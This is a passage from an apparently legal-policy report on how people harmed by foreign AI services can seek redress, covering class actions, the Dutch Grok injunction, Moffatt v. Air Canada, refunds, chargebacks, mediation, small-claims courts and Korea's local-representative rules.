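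Until the proposed class action law passes, Korean users of foreign AI services cannot bring a class action for damages outside securities law. The Citizens' Coalition for Economic Justice, a civic group, was calling for the law in September, and business groups were still trying to stop it in late October.

### Canada, Australia and Japan

In most Canadian provinces, a judge must certify a class action before it can go ahead. The judge asks, among other things, whether the members' claims raise common questions and whether a class action is the best way to answer them. Quebec's test is easier to meet, which makes the province attractive for consumer claims. The ChatGPT subscribers in Toronto would also have to deal with the class-action waiver in OpenAI's terms.

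In Australia, seven people with related claims can start a class action in the Federal Court without certification, and a company that wants to stop it has to persuade the judge. The group can include people who live abroad, as the High Court of Australia confirmed in *BHP v Impiombato* (2022). The subscriber in Seoul could therefore belong to an Australian group if its lawyers defined it to include her and her claim was similar enough to the others.

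Japan divides collective actions into two stages. An approved consumer organisation first asks the court to declare that a business owes money to a large number of consumers for a common reason. If it wins, consumers can join and the court works out what each should receive. Consumers therefore do not have to decide whether to join until they know the business is liable. In the first case under this procedure, an organisation sued Tokyo Medical University, which had secretly marked down women and some other applicants in its entrance exam. More than 500 applicants eventually got money back, mostly exam fees.

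The Japanese procedure mainly covers financial losses connected with consumer contracts. It works well for a wrongful subscription charge, but someone like the man in Lyon could not use it.

### The UK after *Lloyd v Google*

An old English court rule lets one person sue for everyone who has "the same interest" in a claim, without asking them to sign up. Richard Lloyd, a consumer campaigner, used it to sue Google on behalf of more than 4 million iPhone users whose browsing it had allegedly tracked in 2011 and 2012. He suggested damages of £750 each, or about £3 billion in total.

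The UK Supreme Court rejected the claim in *Lloyd v Google* (2021). Under the data-protection law of the time, each person had to prove financial loss or distress, and losing control of their data was not enough. Damages would also have varied with how much Google had tracked each person. The judges said that Lloyd could first have asked for a ruling that Google had broken the law, leaving individuals to claim damages afterwards. But that first stage would have produced no money to pay for the case, so investors had no reason to fund it.

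Opt-out claims for damages have since depended mainly on competition law. BEUC reports that in April 2026 the Competition Appeal Tribunal approved a £2 billion claim by the consumer group Which? against Apple on behalf of about 40 million users of Apple devices. Competition law may even achieve something close to what Lloyd wanted. Law360's *Meta Fails To Cut Novel Damages From Facebook Data Claim* reports that Meta failed to stop a claim on behalf of millions of Facebook users from seeking damages for the use of their personal data.

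But lawyers cannot turn every complaint into a competition claim. In March 2026 the Court of Appeal blocked an £800 million claim against water companies because it depended on a breach of their reporting duties, which only the regulator could enforce.

### Cases against AI providers outside the United States

The most successful collective action by people an AI service had harmed was a Dutch case about Grok. In late December 2025 Elon Musk announced that users of X could edit pictures with the chatbot. Many used it to undress people in photos without their consent. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, including 23,000 that appeared to depict children.

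Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that combats online sexual abuse, sued xAI, X Corp. and X's Irish company in Amsterdam, seeking an injunction, not damages. The Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026) relied on Article 79 of the GDPR for jurisdiction over xAI, treating Offlimits as if it were the person whose data the company had processed. This was a generous reading because the GDPR protects individuals, not foundations, and an appeal court might disagree. For claims outside the GDPR, the judge based jurisdiction over the Irish company on the EU rule for torts, and jurisdiction over the American companies on the close connection between the claims.

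Because Offlimits sought no money, it had to meet only a lighter version of the WAMCA's conditions and did not have to show how many people supported it. The companies said they had already blocked such images, but on 9 March, three days before the hearing, Offlimits had used Grok to make a video of a real man undressing, and Grok did not check whether he had consented. The companies also argued that users create the images and Grok is only a tool. The judge answered that xAI controls the tool and is the right party to prevent its misuse, whether or not it is also liable.

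On 26 March 2026 the judge prohibited xAI from producing sexual images that show people living in the Netherlands undressed without their consent, and from producing child sexual abuse images there. Each of the three companies faces a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €10 million, if it violates its part of the order. The companies had to pay Offlimits only €2,227 in costs. The case took five weeks, whereas SOMI needed 26 months just to get permission to pursue damages against X.

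The people in the images received nothing. Any penalties would go to Offlimits. The judge left open whether xAI was liable to the victims, who would have to prove its liability in another case.

In May 2025, a German consumer association, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, also sought an order without damages, asking a court in Cologne to stop Meta from training AI on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram. The court refused, finding in a preliminary review that Meta had a legitimate interest in using the posts.

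Two British attempts at representative actions failed because of the "same interest" rule. Andrew Prismall sued Google and its AI company DeepMind on behalf of 1.6 million patients whose hospital records DeepMind had received for a medical app that did not itself use AI. The Court of Appeal rejected the claim in December 2024 because the patients' circumstances differed too much. The following month, a High Court judge refused to let one copyright owner represent about 50,000 others against Stability AI, the maker of an image generator. The group included only people whose pictures the company had used in training, so the court could not identify its members without first deciding part of the case.

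Copyright owners have done better in Germany through an organisation that already manages their rights. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) describes how GEMA, which collects royalties for musicians, sued OpenAI over song lyrics. A Munich court ruled in GEMA's favour in November 2025.

| Claimant | Defendant | People represented | Money sought | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offlimits (Netherlands) | xAI and two X companies | People in the Netherlands whom Grok might undress; no number | None | Interim order granted, March 2026 |
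| Verbraucherzentrale NRW (Germany) | Meta | Adult Facebook and Instagram users; no number | None | Interim order refused, May 2025 |
| Andrew Prismall (UK) | Google and DeepMind | 1.6 million patients | Damages, no fixed total | Rejected on appeal, December 2024 |
| A copyright owner, alongside Getty Images (UK) | Stability AI | About 50,000 copyright owners | Damages, no fixed total | Representative claim refused, January 2025 |
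| GEMA (Germany) | OpenAI | Writers of nine songs | Damages, amount not yet decided | Won at first instance, November 2025 |

The Canadian authors' class action against Meta has also failed.

None of these cases had led to a payment to users of an AI service by early December 2026. By contrast, BEUC reports that Apple agreed in a May 2026 settlement to pay $250 million to people in the United States who had bought iPhones advertised with AI features that it did not deliver. They will receive between $25 and $95 each.

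Claimants with larger individual losses have sued alone. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *A UK MP’s lawsuit could decide whether xAI answers for what Grok* that the British MP Jess Asato is suing xAI in London over sexualised images. Quell (2026) reports in *Amsterdam company sues OpenAI over data sharing* that Icecat, a Dutch data company, wants €155 million from OpenAI for using its databases.

### What businesses fear, and how consumer organisations reply

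Businesses worry most about the size of opt-out claims. In May 2025 noyb threatened Meta with a collective action over AI training and calculated that €500 for each of Meta's 400 million European users would total €200 billion. Sums this large add to the pressure to settle weak claims.

Korean businesses add that such a claim could destroy a small company. Edaily's *G7 어디도 없다...'집단소송 3종세트'에 기업 고사 위기* (2026) reports that the average Korean venture company has assets of 8.5 billion won (about $6 million) and 23 employees. If it leaked the data of 100,000 customers and had to pay each of them 100,000 won, it would owe more than its total assets. Edaily also reports that critics at a forum in October warned that the reform would discourage investors. These concerns are reasonable, but they don't justify protecting OpenAI or Google from Korean class actions, and lawmakers could address them by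 capping what small companies owe.

Critics also call the reform unusual. Edaily wrote that only the United States, Canada and the UK use opt-out procedures, and that the UK does so only for competition claims. The Netherlands and Australia also use them, though Germany, France and Japan chose opt-in.

The Korean proposal to allow class actions over past events is harder to defend. *쿠팡 3조7550억·SKT 1조3480억⋯집단소송 소급 적용땐 중첩 우려* (김, 2026) reports a law professor's objection that companies that have already paid large fines would be punished twice. Supporters can answer that the fines went to the state and that victims already had a right to damages. But Coupang could not have foreseen that millions of people would be able to enforce that right at once.

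Consumer organisations reply that few people would sue alone, and BEUC's *Collective redress two years on* (2024) blames the cost, complexity and length of legal proceedings. As for weak claims, the EU's directive requires a court or public authority to approve settlements. According to the European Commission's *Representative Actions Directive*, member states must also prevent conflicts of interest and stop investors who fund a case from diverting it away from consumers' interests.

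Those safeguards vary between member states. BEUC found that about a third of them let a court reject an unfair settlement and also let consumers refuse to be bound by it, while Austria, Italy and Lithuania seem to have neither protection. But there is little evidence so far in Europe to support the fear of a flood of claims. Few organisations have sued AI providers, and the one that won most quickly did not ask for money.

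## Complaints, mediation and small-claims procedures

Someone who has lost $20 to a chatbot company is unlikely to hire a lawyer or find a group to join. They can ask the company, an app store or a card company for a refund, go to a mediator, or use a court with a simplified procedure for small sums. Only the court can force the company to pay, and filing a case may cost more than $20.

### Refunds from the company or the app store

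OpenAI's *How do I request a refund for my ChatGPT subscription?* describes payments as generally non-refundable. OpenAI may still give refunds for a verified billing error, an unauthorised charge or a documented failure of the service. Customers who have not used a subscription can also request a refund within seven days of the charge, but OpenAI does not guarantee one. Forgetting to cancel is not normally grounds for a refund.

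Residents of some countries have better refund terms. In Korea, customers get a full refund if they ask within seven days and have not used the service. After that, they get a prorated refund for the rest of the period. In the EU, the UK and Turkey, customers get a prorated refund only if they cancel within 14 days of purchase.

If the company is OpenAI, the subscriber in Seoul can ask for the full $20 back as a billing error, because she cancelled before the company charged her. If OpenAI had no record of her cancellation, she could still recover most of the month's fee by asking promptly. She can make the request for free through a chat window on OpenAI's help site.

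People who subscribed to an AI service through an iPhone app have to ask Apple for a refund rather than the provider. After the long ChatGPT outage of June 2025, OpenAI automatically credited its other paying subscribers in Korea. According to OpenAI's *June 10th Service Disruption FAQ*, Apple customers had to report a problem to Apple, and OpenAI suggested wording for the report. An app store's refusal is not a legal ruling, so the customer can still pursue the claim elsewhere.

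### Reversing a card payment

In a chargeback, the customer's card company takes a payment back from the merchant under the rules of a network such as Visa. The procedure normally costs the customer nothing. Merchants that accept cards have agreed to those rules and cannot opt out, but they can send evidence that the charge was correct. A chargeback can work even if the merchant has no local office and ignores its email.

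After 37 people complained about sites imitating ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, the Korea Consumer Agency, a public body, recommended paying by a card that offers chargebacks. The Asia Business Daily's *Korea Consumer Agency Analyzes 37 Cases of Damages* reports that most of the sites operated from abroad and many never answered refund requests. One woman paid 39,000 won (about $26) for a year of "Gemmy AI", believing it was Google's Gemini. She asked for a refund the same day, but the company refused. Customers have 120 days from the purchase to request a chargeback with Visa, Mastercard or American Express, and 180 days with UnionPay.

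After a chargeback, the company can still argue that the customer owes the money. OpenAI also will not issue a separate refund while a card dispute is open, so it makes sense to ask the company for a refund first and use a chargeback only if that fails. In cases of fraud, however, OpenAI's *Unauthorized ChatGPT or API Credit Purchase Charges* advises victims to contact their bank immediately.

In June 2026, criminals used hundreds of Koreans' stolen card details to buy ChatGPT Pro subscriptions at 299,000 won ($196) each. Lee reports in *Fraudulent ChatGPT Pro charges spark alarm* (2026) that 858 of the 1,368 Pro payments in Korea that month looked fraudulent. NICE, the Korean firm that processed the payments, cancelled more than 700 and was still investigating the rest.

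Yoo (2026) explains in *Over 800 People Hit by Unauthorized ChatGPT Charges of 299,000 Won* that card statements showed NICE's name instead of OpenAI's, which made the fraud harder to recognise. But a company in Korea could cancel the payments, so the victims did not need to pursue OpenAI in San Francisco.

Payments through NICE also count as domestic, so a Korean subscriber who pays that way may be unable to use the international chargeback procedure and may have to rely on her card company's own rules. Korean card companies generally cover fraudulent charges made in the 60 days before the customer reports them, but this protection does not extend to an unwanted renewal, which is not card theft.

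Korean law gives customers who pay in instalments stronger rights against the card company. In July 2024 the online marketplace TMON stopped paying its sellers, and many customers lost holidays they had paid for. In April 2026 a mediation committee decided two test cases, telling one card company to refund a customer's instalments in full and another to cancel the instalments a customer still owed. The Asia Business Daily's *FSS Recognizes Right of Withdrawal and Right of Defense Against Card Companies* reports that customers had filed 11,696 similar complaints, worth about 13.2 billion won ($9 million). Bizhankook's *Card Companies Begin Installment Refunds 2 Years After TMON-WeMakePrice Crisis* reports that the refunds began two years after the collapse and excluded people who had paid in one sum. A chatbot subscriber normally pays each month's fee in one sum, so these rights would not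 help her.

### Dispute bodies in the European Union

Alternative dispute resolution (ADR) means taking a complaint to an independent body that proposes or imposes a solution without a court. The European Commission's *Consumer Redress Landscape* explains that ADR usually costs consumers little or nothing and that most cases end within 90 days. Some countries make companies take part. National rules determine whether the result is a binding decision or a recommendation.

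If the company is in another member state, the consumer usually has to use a body there. A ChatGPT subscriber in Lyon would probably complain to an Irish body and might need to translate the complaint into English. European Consumer Centres, a network run by the EU's member states, Iceland and Norway, give free advice and contact companies on consumers' behalf, but cannot order anyone to pay.

Until 2025 the EU had a website, the Online Dispute Resolution platform, that passed complaints about online purchases to these bodies. Consumers submitted about 234,000 complaints in nine years, more than half of them cross-border, according to PayTechLaw's *The End of the ODR platform*. But a complaint could go to a dispute body only if the company agreed, and companies agreed in 2% of cases. That amounted to about 200 cases a year across the EU, according to *Regulation (EU) 2024/3228* (2024), which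 abolished the platform. This figure doesn't count companies that may have paid after receiving a complaint.

The EU's Online Dispute Resolution platform stopped accepting complaints on 20 March 2025 and closed on 20 July. In September 2026, OpenAI still told consumers in its European terms that they could use the platform to raise a dispute.

The EU has since revised the rules for the dispute bodies in *Directive (EU) 2025/2647* (2025). The directive covers digital services provided in exchange for personal data, so users of a free chatbot can complain too. The procedure must be free or cost only a nominal fee. A body can handle similar complaints together if it informs the consumers. Anyone whose result relied on automated decision-making can ask for a human to review it.

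A company based in the EU will have to state within 20 working days, or 30 if the dispute is complex, whether it will take part in alternative dispute resolution (ADR). It can refuse, and the ADR body can treat silence as a refusal. Member states have until March 2028 to pass the necessary laws, which will apply from 20 September 2028, according to Digital Watch's *ADR deadline falls for European Commission digital consumer redress tool*.

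The Directive also extends ADR to companies outside the EU, which account for at least two in five online purchases by EU consumers. It covers such a company only if the company directs its business at the consumer's country, a condition that also applies under the rule that lets consumers sue at home. But the consumer and the company have to request the procedure jointly, and a company outside the EU has no duty to reply.

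Legal scholars disagree about how much this will achieve. EAPIL's *Directive (EU) 2025/2647 Amending the ADR Framework for Consumer Disputes* (2026) describes the extension as particularly significant, while Schmitz calls it "at best symbolic". For small harms, Schmitz is closer to the truth, because a start-up in Austin that is willing to sign a joint request over $20 would probably prefer to refund the money.

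The man in Lyon cannot use these bodies because he has no contract with the provider. He might have another option if the false accusation had appeared in a public post by Grok on X. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, people who report illegal content to an online platform can take its decision to an independent dispute body. *Complaints about online platforms often go nowhere* (Tan, 2026) reports that one such body, Appeals Centre Europe, reversed the platform's decision in over 75% of its 1,500 rulings. The platform does not have to follow the ruling, and the procedure is unlikely to cover an answer in a private chat.

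### Mediation in South Korea

The Korea Consumer Agency gives consumers free advice and contacts businesses on their behalf. It received 19,418 requests for advice about cross-border purchases in 2023, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Overseas Direct Purchase Consumer Inquiries Up 136%*. Many were about airline tickets.

The Agency's record on small subscriptions is mixed. The Asia Business Daily's *Foreign Language Learning Labeled as Free Trial* describes 151 disputes over free trials that turned into paid services. Consumers got all their money back in 42% of cases, part of it in 27% and nothing in 31%. Nearly three quarters of the disputes involved less than 100,000 won (about $70). Companies with staff in Korea may be more willing to negotiate than those without, so disputes with foreign AI providers could turn out worse for consumers.

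If negotiation fails, the Agency's Consumer Dispute Mediation Committee can propose a settlement. Complaints about personal data can go to a separate body, the Personal Information Dispute Mediation Committee, which can propose that a company correct or delete data as well as pay damages. This would suit a Korean in the same position as the man in Lyon. The Personal Information Protection Commission's *Personal Information Dispute Mediation* explains that the procedure is free and that a settlement both sides accept has the same force as a final court judgment. A company can reject the proposal, but under a 2023 amendment it counts as having accepted if it does not answer within 15 days.

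A group of at least 50 people with the same complaint can apply for collective mediation. If the company accepts the result, the committee can recommend that it also compensate people who did not apply.

This procedure has failed in several of Korea's largest privacy cases. In October 2021 the privacy committee proposed that Facebook pay 300,000 won (about $250 at the time) to each of 181 users whose data it had given to other companies without consent, and tell them who had received the data. Nearly all the claimants accepted, but Meta, Facebook's owner, refused by email (Kang, *Meta, Facebook Privacy Data Breach Dispute Mediation Proposal Acceptance Rejection*). The users could then seek compensation only by suing.

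SK Telecom rejected two compensation proposals after hackers took data on about 23 million of its customers in 2025. The privacy committee proposed 300,000 won each for about 4,000 applicants. The Asia Business Daily's *Beyond Mediation to the Court* reports that the company rejected this in November 2025, when more than 9,000 people had already sued it. The consumer committee then proposed 100,000 won each for 58 people, half in phone-bill discounts and half in loyalty points. The company rejected that too on 30 January 2026, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SK Telecom Rejects Consumer Agency's Proposal to Compensate Hacking Victims*.

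The sums for the applicants were small. Facebook would have paid 54 million won (about $46,000) in total, and SK Telecom about 1.2 billion won (about $800,000) under the privacy committee's proposal. But Facebook had shared the data of at least 3.3 million Koreans, and giving each of them 300,000 won would have cost 990 billion won. For SK Telecom, paying every victim would have cost about 7 trillion won, nearly $5 billion. Accepting would not have obliged either company to pay everyone, but paying the other victims nothing would have been hard to justify.

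Voluntary mediation therefore works worst when a company has harmed many people in the same way, as is usual with small harms from AI services. The subscriber in Seoul has a better chance in mediation if her wrongful charge was a one-off mistake than if the company also wrongly charged a million others.

### Australia's missing ombudsman

An ombudsman is an independent official or body that investigates complaints, usually for free. Australians unhappy with online services often turn to the country's telecommunications ombudsman. Tan reports that it had received 1,780 complaints about online shops, search engines and social media since the start of 2023, with 20% more in 2025 than in 2024. The most common problem was getting into an account, followed by disputed charges. Neither this ombudsman nor any other has the power to decide these complaints.

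Complaints probably cover a small fraction of the problems. In a survey by Australia's Consumer Policy Research Centre, four in five people said they had had a problem with a digital service in the past year. Two in three of those who complained were dissatisfied with the result.

Under the Australian government's rules on scams, banks, telephone companies and large digital platforms had until 1 September 2026 to join a scheme run by the Australian Financial Complaints Authority. The scheme does not cover complaints about wrongful subscription charges or closed accounts. An Australian with such a complaint can still go to a state tribunal, but has to pay a fee and, if the company is abroad, find a way to enforce the order.

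### Small-claims courts

The European Small Claims Procedure handles cross-border disputes over up to €5,000 in every EU member state except Denmark. The claimant fills in a form and attaches evidence such as receipts, and does not need a lawyer. The court sends the papers to the company within 14 days, the company has 30 days to answer, and the court should then give judgment or ask for more information within another 30 days. Any hearing usually takes place by video, and the judgment is enforceable across the participating countries without further approval. The claimant pays a court fee, which varies between countries. The loser normally pays the costs, but only those proportionate to the claim.

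A subscriber in Lyon could use the European Small Claims Procedure against OpenAI Ireland, but not against a company based only in Texas. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 861/2007* (2007), a case is cross-border only if at least one side lives or is based in a member state other than the court's. If the subscriber sues the Texan company in France, neither side meets this condition, so the subscriber would have to use the ordinary French procedure and send the papers to the United States. The Regulation also excludes defamation and violations of privacy, which rules out most of what the subscriber might claim.

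British consumers lost access to the European Small Claims Procedure when the UK left the EU. They can use the small-claims track in England, where the lowest court fee has long been £35, but ChatGPT subscribers would have to sue an American company.

Korean courts have a simplified procedure for claims of up to 30 million won (about $20,000). The judge can begin by sending the company a recommendation to pay, which becomes final if the company does not object within two weeks. The court fee is very low, but the cost of serving court papers on an American company makes the procedure uneconomic for the subscriber in Seoul.

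| Route | Cost to the claimant | Must the company take part? | Does the result bind it? | Can it reach a provider with no local office? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own complaint form | Nothing | No | Only if it agrees to pay | Yes, if it replies |
| App-store refund | Nothing | The store decides | The money is returned, without a legal ruling | Yes, for purchases through the store |
| Card chargeback | Nothing | Yes, under the network's rules | The money is returned, but the company can still claim it | Yes |
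| EU dispute body | Nothing or a small fee | Only in some countries and sectors | Depends on national rules | Only if the company agrees |
| Korean mediation | Nothing | It can reject the proposal | Yes, once both sides accept | Only if the company cooperates |
| European Small Claims Procedure | A court fee | Yes | Yes | Not if it is based only outside the EU and the consumer sues at home |
| Ordinary small-claims court | A court fee, often more than $20 | Yes | Yes, in the court's own country | Sometimes, after service abroad |

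### Suing the local business: *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

The best-known small claim over a chatbot succeeded against a local company. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and the same day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers could apply for the discount up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket, even if they had already travelled. Moffatt bought flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back for more than C$1,600 and applied within a week. The airline refused because its policy, which was explained on a page linked in the chatbot's answer, did not allow applications after travel.

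An airline employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Moffatt still had no refund after months of emails. Moffatt then went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims mostly online. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented the airline, and the tribunal decided the case from documents without a hearing.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer and that customers did not have to check one part of the website against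 another. The airline also cited its contract terms but never gave the tribunal a copy of the relevant ones.

Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees. The fees were worth risking for a loss of that size, but they would be more than four times the amount in dispute for a Vancouver subscriber wrongly charged US$20.

Moffatt did not need to find out who had made the chatbot, and Air Canada never told the tribunal. The airline had sold the tickets and operated in Canada, so nobody argued about jurisdiction or had to send papers abroad. If it had not paid, Moffatt could have enforced the order through the provincial court. Moffatt would have faced all these problems in a claim against a foreign company that had supplied the underlying model, and would also have had to show that the supplier owed a duty to an airline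 customer it had never dealt with. A deployer that has to pay for its supplier's mistake can try to recover the money under its contract with the supplier, but the customer does not have to wait for the outcome.

The subscriber in Seoul has no deployer to sue, because she bought the chatbot directly from its provider, and a payment firm such as NICE promised her nothing about the service. The man in Lyon has none either, because his acquaintance used the chatbot directly. If a French recruitment agency had used it to screen applicants and rejected him over the invented criminal record, he could bring a claim against a business in his own country.

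## Consumer and data-protection agencies, and the duty to appoint a local representative

A subscriber in Seoul whom a foreign chatbot company overcharged by $20 has little reason to sue, but a public agency could investigate on behalf of everyone the company overcharged. Taxpayers fund the agency's work, so the case does not have to recover its own costs. The company's arbitration clause does not bind the agency, which never agreed to it. Whether the subscriber gets her $20 back depends on what the agency has the power to do after finding a violation.

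### What agencies can do

Most agencies can investigate a company and demand documents and explanations that a single customer could not get. Their findings can help a private claim. In the EU, for example, an organisation that sues on behalf of consumers can use an authority's final decision as evidence that the company broke the law.

A fine punishes the company and may deter others, but the money normally goes to the state. An agency that corrects unfair contract terms can remove a San Francisco forum clause for every customer in the country at once, but customers get no refund of what they have already paid. Data-protection agencies can usually order a company to correct or delete personal data. That is most of what the man in Lyon wants, but in Europe only a court, not a data-protection agency, can award him compensation.

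Victims receive money only if a business is ordered, or agrees, to compensate them, and agencies differ most in their power to secure this. Britain's consumer agency can order redress itself. Australian and American agencies generally have to ask a court or negotiate a settlement. South Korea's E-Commerce Act lets the Korea Fair Trade Commission order a business to take measures that relieve consumers' losses, but the country's AI law contains no comparable power.

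### The representative under Korea's AI Basic Act

An agency first has to reach a company that may have no office in the country. Several laws therefore require large foreign companies to appoint a domestic representative, a local person or firm that deals with the authorities for them.

Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a guide from a Korean law firm, sets out who has this duty under the AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026. It applies to an AI company without an address or place of business in Korea if the company meets any one of these conditions:

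- Its total revenue in the previous year was at least 1 trillion won (about $660 million).
- Its revenue from AI services in the previous year was at least 10 billion won (about $6.6 million).
- It had more than a million Korean users a day on average over the last three months of the previous year.
- The ministry responsible for the Act has fined it for disobeying a corrective order.

A company with a Korean subsidiary may still need a representative. An official at the Ministry of Science and ICT, which enforces the Act, told ZDNet Korea in August 2026 that the duty depends on who actually runs the service. If the foreign head office runs it, having a local subsidiary doesn't remove the duty. The ministry considers OpenAI subject to the rule even though it has a Korean company.

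The representative can be a Korean company or a law firm under the draft rules described in The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*. 이 (2026), a Korean lawyer, explains in *국내대리인 역할은 무엇?* ("What does a domestic representative do?") that the representative has three tasks. It submits the safety results that the law requires from developers of the most powerful models. It asks the ministry to confirm whether a system counts as "high-impact", a category that includes AI used in healthcare, hiring and lending. It also supports the company's safety measures for high-impact systems, which includes checking that the documents are accurate and up to date.

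None of this involves users. The company must publish the representative's name, address, telephone number and email address, so the subscriber in Seoul could write to the representative about her $20. But the Act doesn't require the representative to reply or refund her. 이 calls the representative a hand with which users can reach foreign technology companies, which seems inconsistent with her own list of tasks. The ministry official described the representative's purpose more modestly, as connecting the head office with the government.

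She could not sue through the representative either, because its tasks do not include accepting court papers in a private lawsuit. She would still have to serve the company in the United States. If the representative breaks the law while carrying out its tasks, the Act treats the company as the offender. The company therefore cannot blame its representative, but a regulator can use this rule more easily than a customer can.

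### Small fines and a grace period

The Act allows a fine of up to 30 million won (about $20,000) for failing to appoint a representative. The detailed rules set the fine at 20 million won, whether the violation is a company's first or third. 이 thinks this leaves no room for leniency on a first offence. For a company that only just meets the threshold of 1 trillion won in annual revenue, however, the fine is 0.002% of that revenue.

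The ministry has also suspended fines for at least a year, until late January 2027 at the earliest. During this period it investigates only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or human rights violations. Lawyers disagree about whether it can still order companies to correct violations. Shin & Kim write that the suspension covers such orders, while Eichen, in an article for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, writes that the ministry can still issue them. Another IAPP article, *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar no bite*, argues that the suspension removes the immediate threat that makes companies comply.

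Compliance so far gives that criticism some support. By August 2026, seven months after the Act took effect, Anthropic was the only foreign company to have appointed and registered a representative. Google was revising its application, and OpenAI had not completed the process. But the size of the fine may not be the main reason for the delays. A ministry official told Digital Today that companies were still deciding how much authority to give a representative, and that they worried less about penalties than about how complying might affect their contracts and position under international law. ZDNet Korea reports an industry explanation that the companies were already talking to the government and saw no urgency. A bill from May 2026 would require them to name a contact person and keep a line of communication open at all times.

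### What the Act offers people an AI system has harmed

The AI Basic Act comes closest to requiring a remedy in its rules on high-impact AI. According to Eichen, under the ministry's guidelines, a business that uses such a system should let people object to its decisions and ask for an explanation, and should set up procedures for redress and compensation. Someone whose loan application was wrongly rejected by a Korean bank's AI would at least have somewhere to complain. However, the guidelines are not legally binding, and they normally don't cover general-purpose chatbot subscriptions.

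Even the bank's customer may have difficulty. Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, warned that a bank that builds its own AI to assess loans could argue that it provides customers with loans, not AI, and so has no duty to tell them about the system (김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*). Applicants who don't know that an AI assessed their application are unlikely to challenge it. At the same seminar in November 2026, Jeong Jun-hwa, a researcher for the National Assembly, said that the Act does not deal adequately with compensation and that lawmakers should discuss how to connect it with existing liability rules and insurance.

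### Representatives who do handle complaints

Two other Korean laws require representatives who are of more use to individuals.

Under Korea's Personal Information Protection Act, the representative takes on the work of a privacy officer, as Prighter's *Designation of Domestic Agents* explains. That work includes handling complaints about personal data, so if a chatbot invented a criminal record for a Korean, that person could send a demand for correction to an address in Korea.

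Before stricter rules took effect in October 2025, South Korea's privacy regulator found that 16 foreign companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft, had appointed law firms or other separate firms as their local representatives even though they had Korean subsidiaries. The rules now require a company with a Korean subsidiary to appoint that subsidiary. OpenAI has since named a representative under the Korean law, according to Digital Today.

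OpenAI must appoint a representative for consumer disputes by 21 January 2027, and this representative would suit the subscriber in Seoul best. All large foreign online sellers will have this duty, and their representatives must handle redress and complaints and respond to KFTC investigations. Yoon & Yang's *Proposed Amendments to E-Commerce Act Enforcement Decree Clarify Domestic Representative Regime* (2026) gives the draft thresholds as annual revenue of at least 1 trillion won or an average of at least a million Korean visitors a month. The KFTC can also trigger the duty by asking a smaller company for documents about a suspected violation that has harmed consumers or is likely to. A small foreign AI company with many unhappy Korean customers could therefore have to appoint a representative too.

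The draft fine for a first failure to appoint a local representative is only 4 million won (about $2,700). But the KFTC could also suspend the company's business for three months, rising to six months for a second violation and twelve for a third. A company that earns millions of dollars a month from Korean subscribers would lose far more from a suspension than from any of the fines. The draft penalties take effect a month after the duty to appoint a representative.

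Under the EU's AI Act, foreign providers of high-risk systems and of general-purpose models must appoint an authorised representative in the EU, which keeps technical documents and responds to the authorities. Users have no right to bring complaints to it. The GDPR requires many companies without an EU base to appoint a separate representative, whom individuals can contact about their data. For example, a man in Lyon who wants a start-up in Austin to correct his data could send his demand to that representative.

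A person in France harmed by a foreign AI service probably could not sue the company's GDPR representative instead of the company. In *Rondon v LexisNexis* (2021), the High Court in London rejected such a claim, holding that the representative's role is to be a point of contact. The decision doesn't bind French courts, but European regulators read the GDPR in much the same way. An AI Act representative may be easier to sue, because it seems to fall within the new Product Liability Directive's definition of an authorised representative, whom an injured person can sue.

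| Law | What the representative does | Must it handle users' complaints? |
|---|---|---|
| Korea, AI Basic Act | Submits safety results, asks about high-impact status, supports safety measures | No |
| Korea, Personal Information Protection Act | Does a privacy officer's work, reports leaks, submits documents to the regulator | Yes, about personal data |
| Korea, E-Commerce Act (from January 2027) | Handles redress, complaints and KFTC investigations | Yes, about purchases |
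| EU, AI Act | Keeps technical documents and answers the authorities | No |
| EU, GDPR | Acts as a contact for regulators and individuals | It must receive them, but the company remains responsible |

### A leak that affected 687 Koreans

Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission was one of the first agencies to fine OpenAI. In March 2023, a software bug let some ChatGPT users see other people's details, including names, email addresses and the last four digits of card numbers. The leak affected 687 users in Korea. That July, the Commission fined OpenAI 3.6 million won, then about $2,800, for failing to report the leak within 24 hours. It did not penalise the company for the leak itself, because it could not conclude that OpenAI had neglected its security duties.

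The 687 users received nothing from the fine, which would have come to about 5,200 won ($4) each if the Commission had divided it among them. To get compensation, they would have had to go to mediation or sue.

The Commission has since used softer methods, including a review of how well AI companies explain their handling of personal data. The Asia Business Daily's *Generative AI Privacy Policies Found Lacking* (2026) reports that foreign services scored about 48 points across three measures, compared with about 72 for Korean ones. Some services explained people's rights only in English, and some handled complaints slowly. Both problems affect anyone in Korea who tries to have a false statement corrected. The Commission planned to issue recommendations and assess the companies again in 2027.

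### The investigation into ChatGPT's paid plan

In February 2025 the Korea Communications Commission, the telecommunications regulator at the time, began investigating nearly the same problem as the Seoul subscriber's. The Asia Business Daily's *Government Imposes First Restrictions on ChatGPT* reports that the commission was examining whether OpenAI had properly told paying users about daily limits and obtained their consent, and whether users could cancel immediately and get a refund. The newspaper estimated from earlier cases against large technology companies that a fine could reach several hundred billion won.

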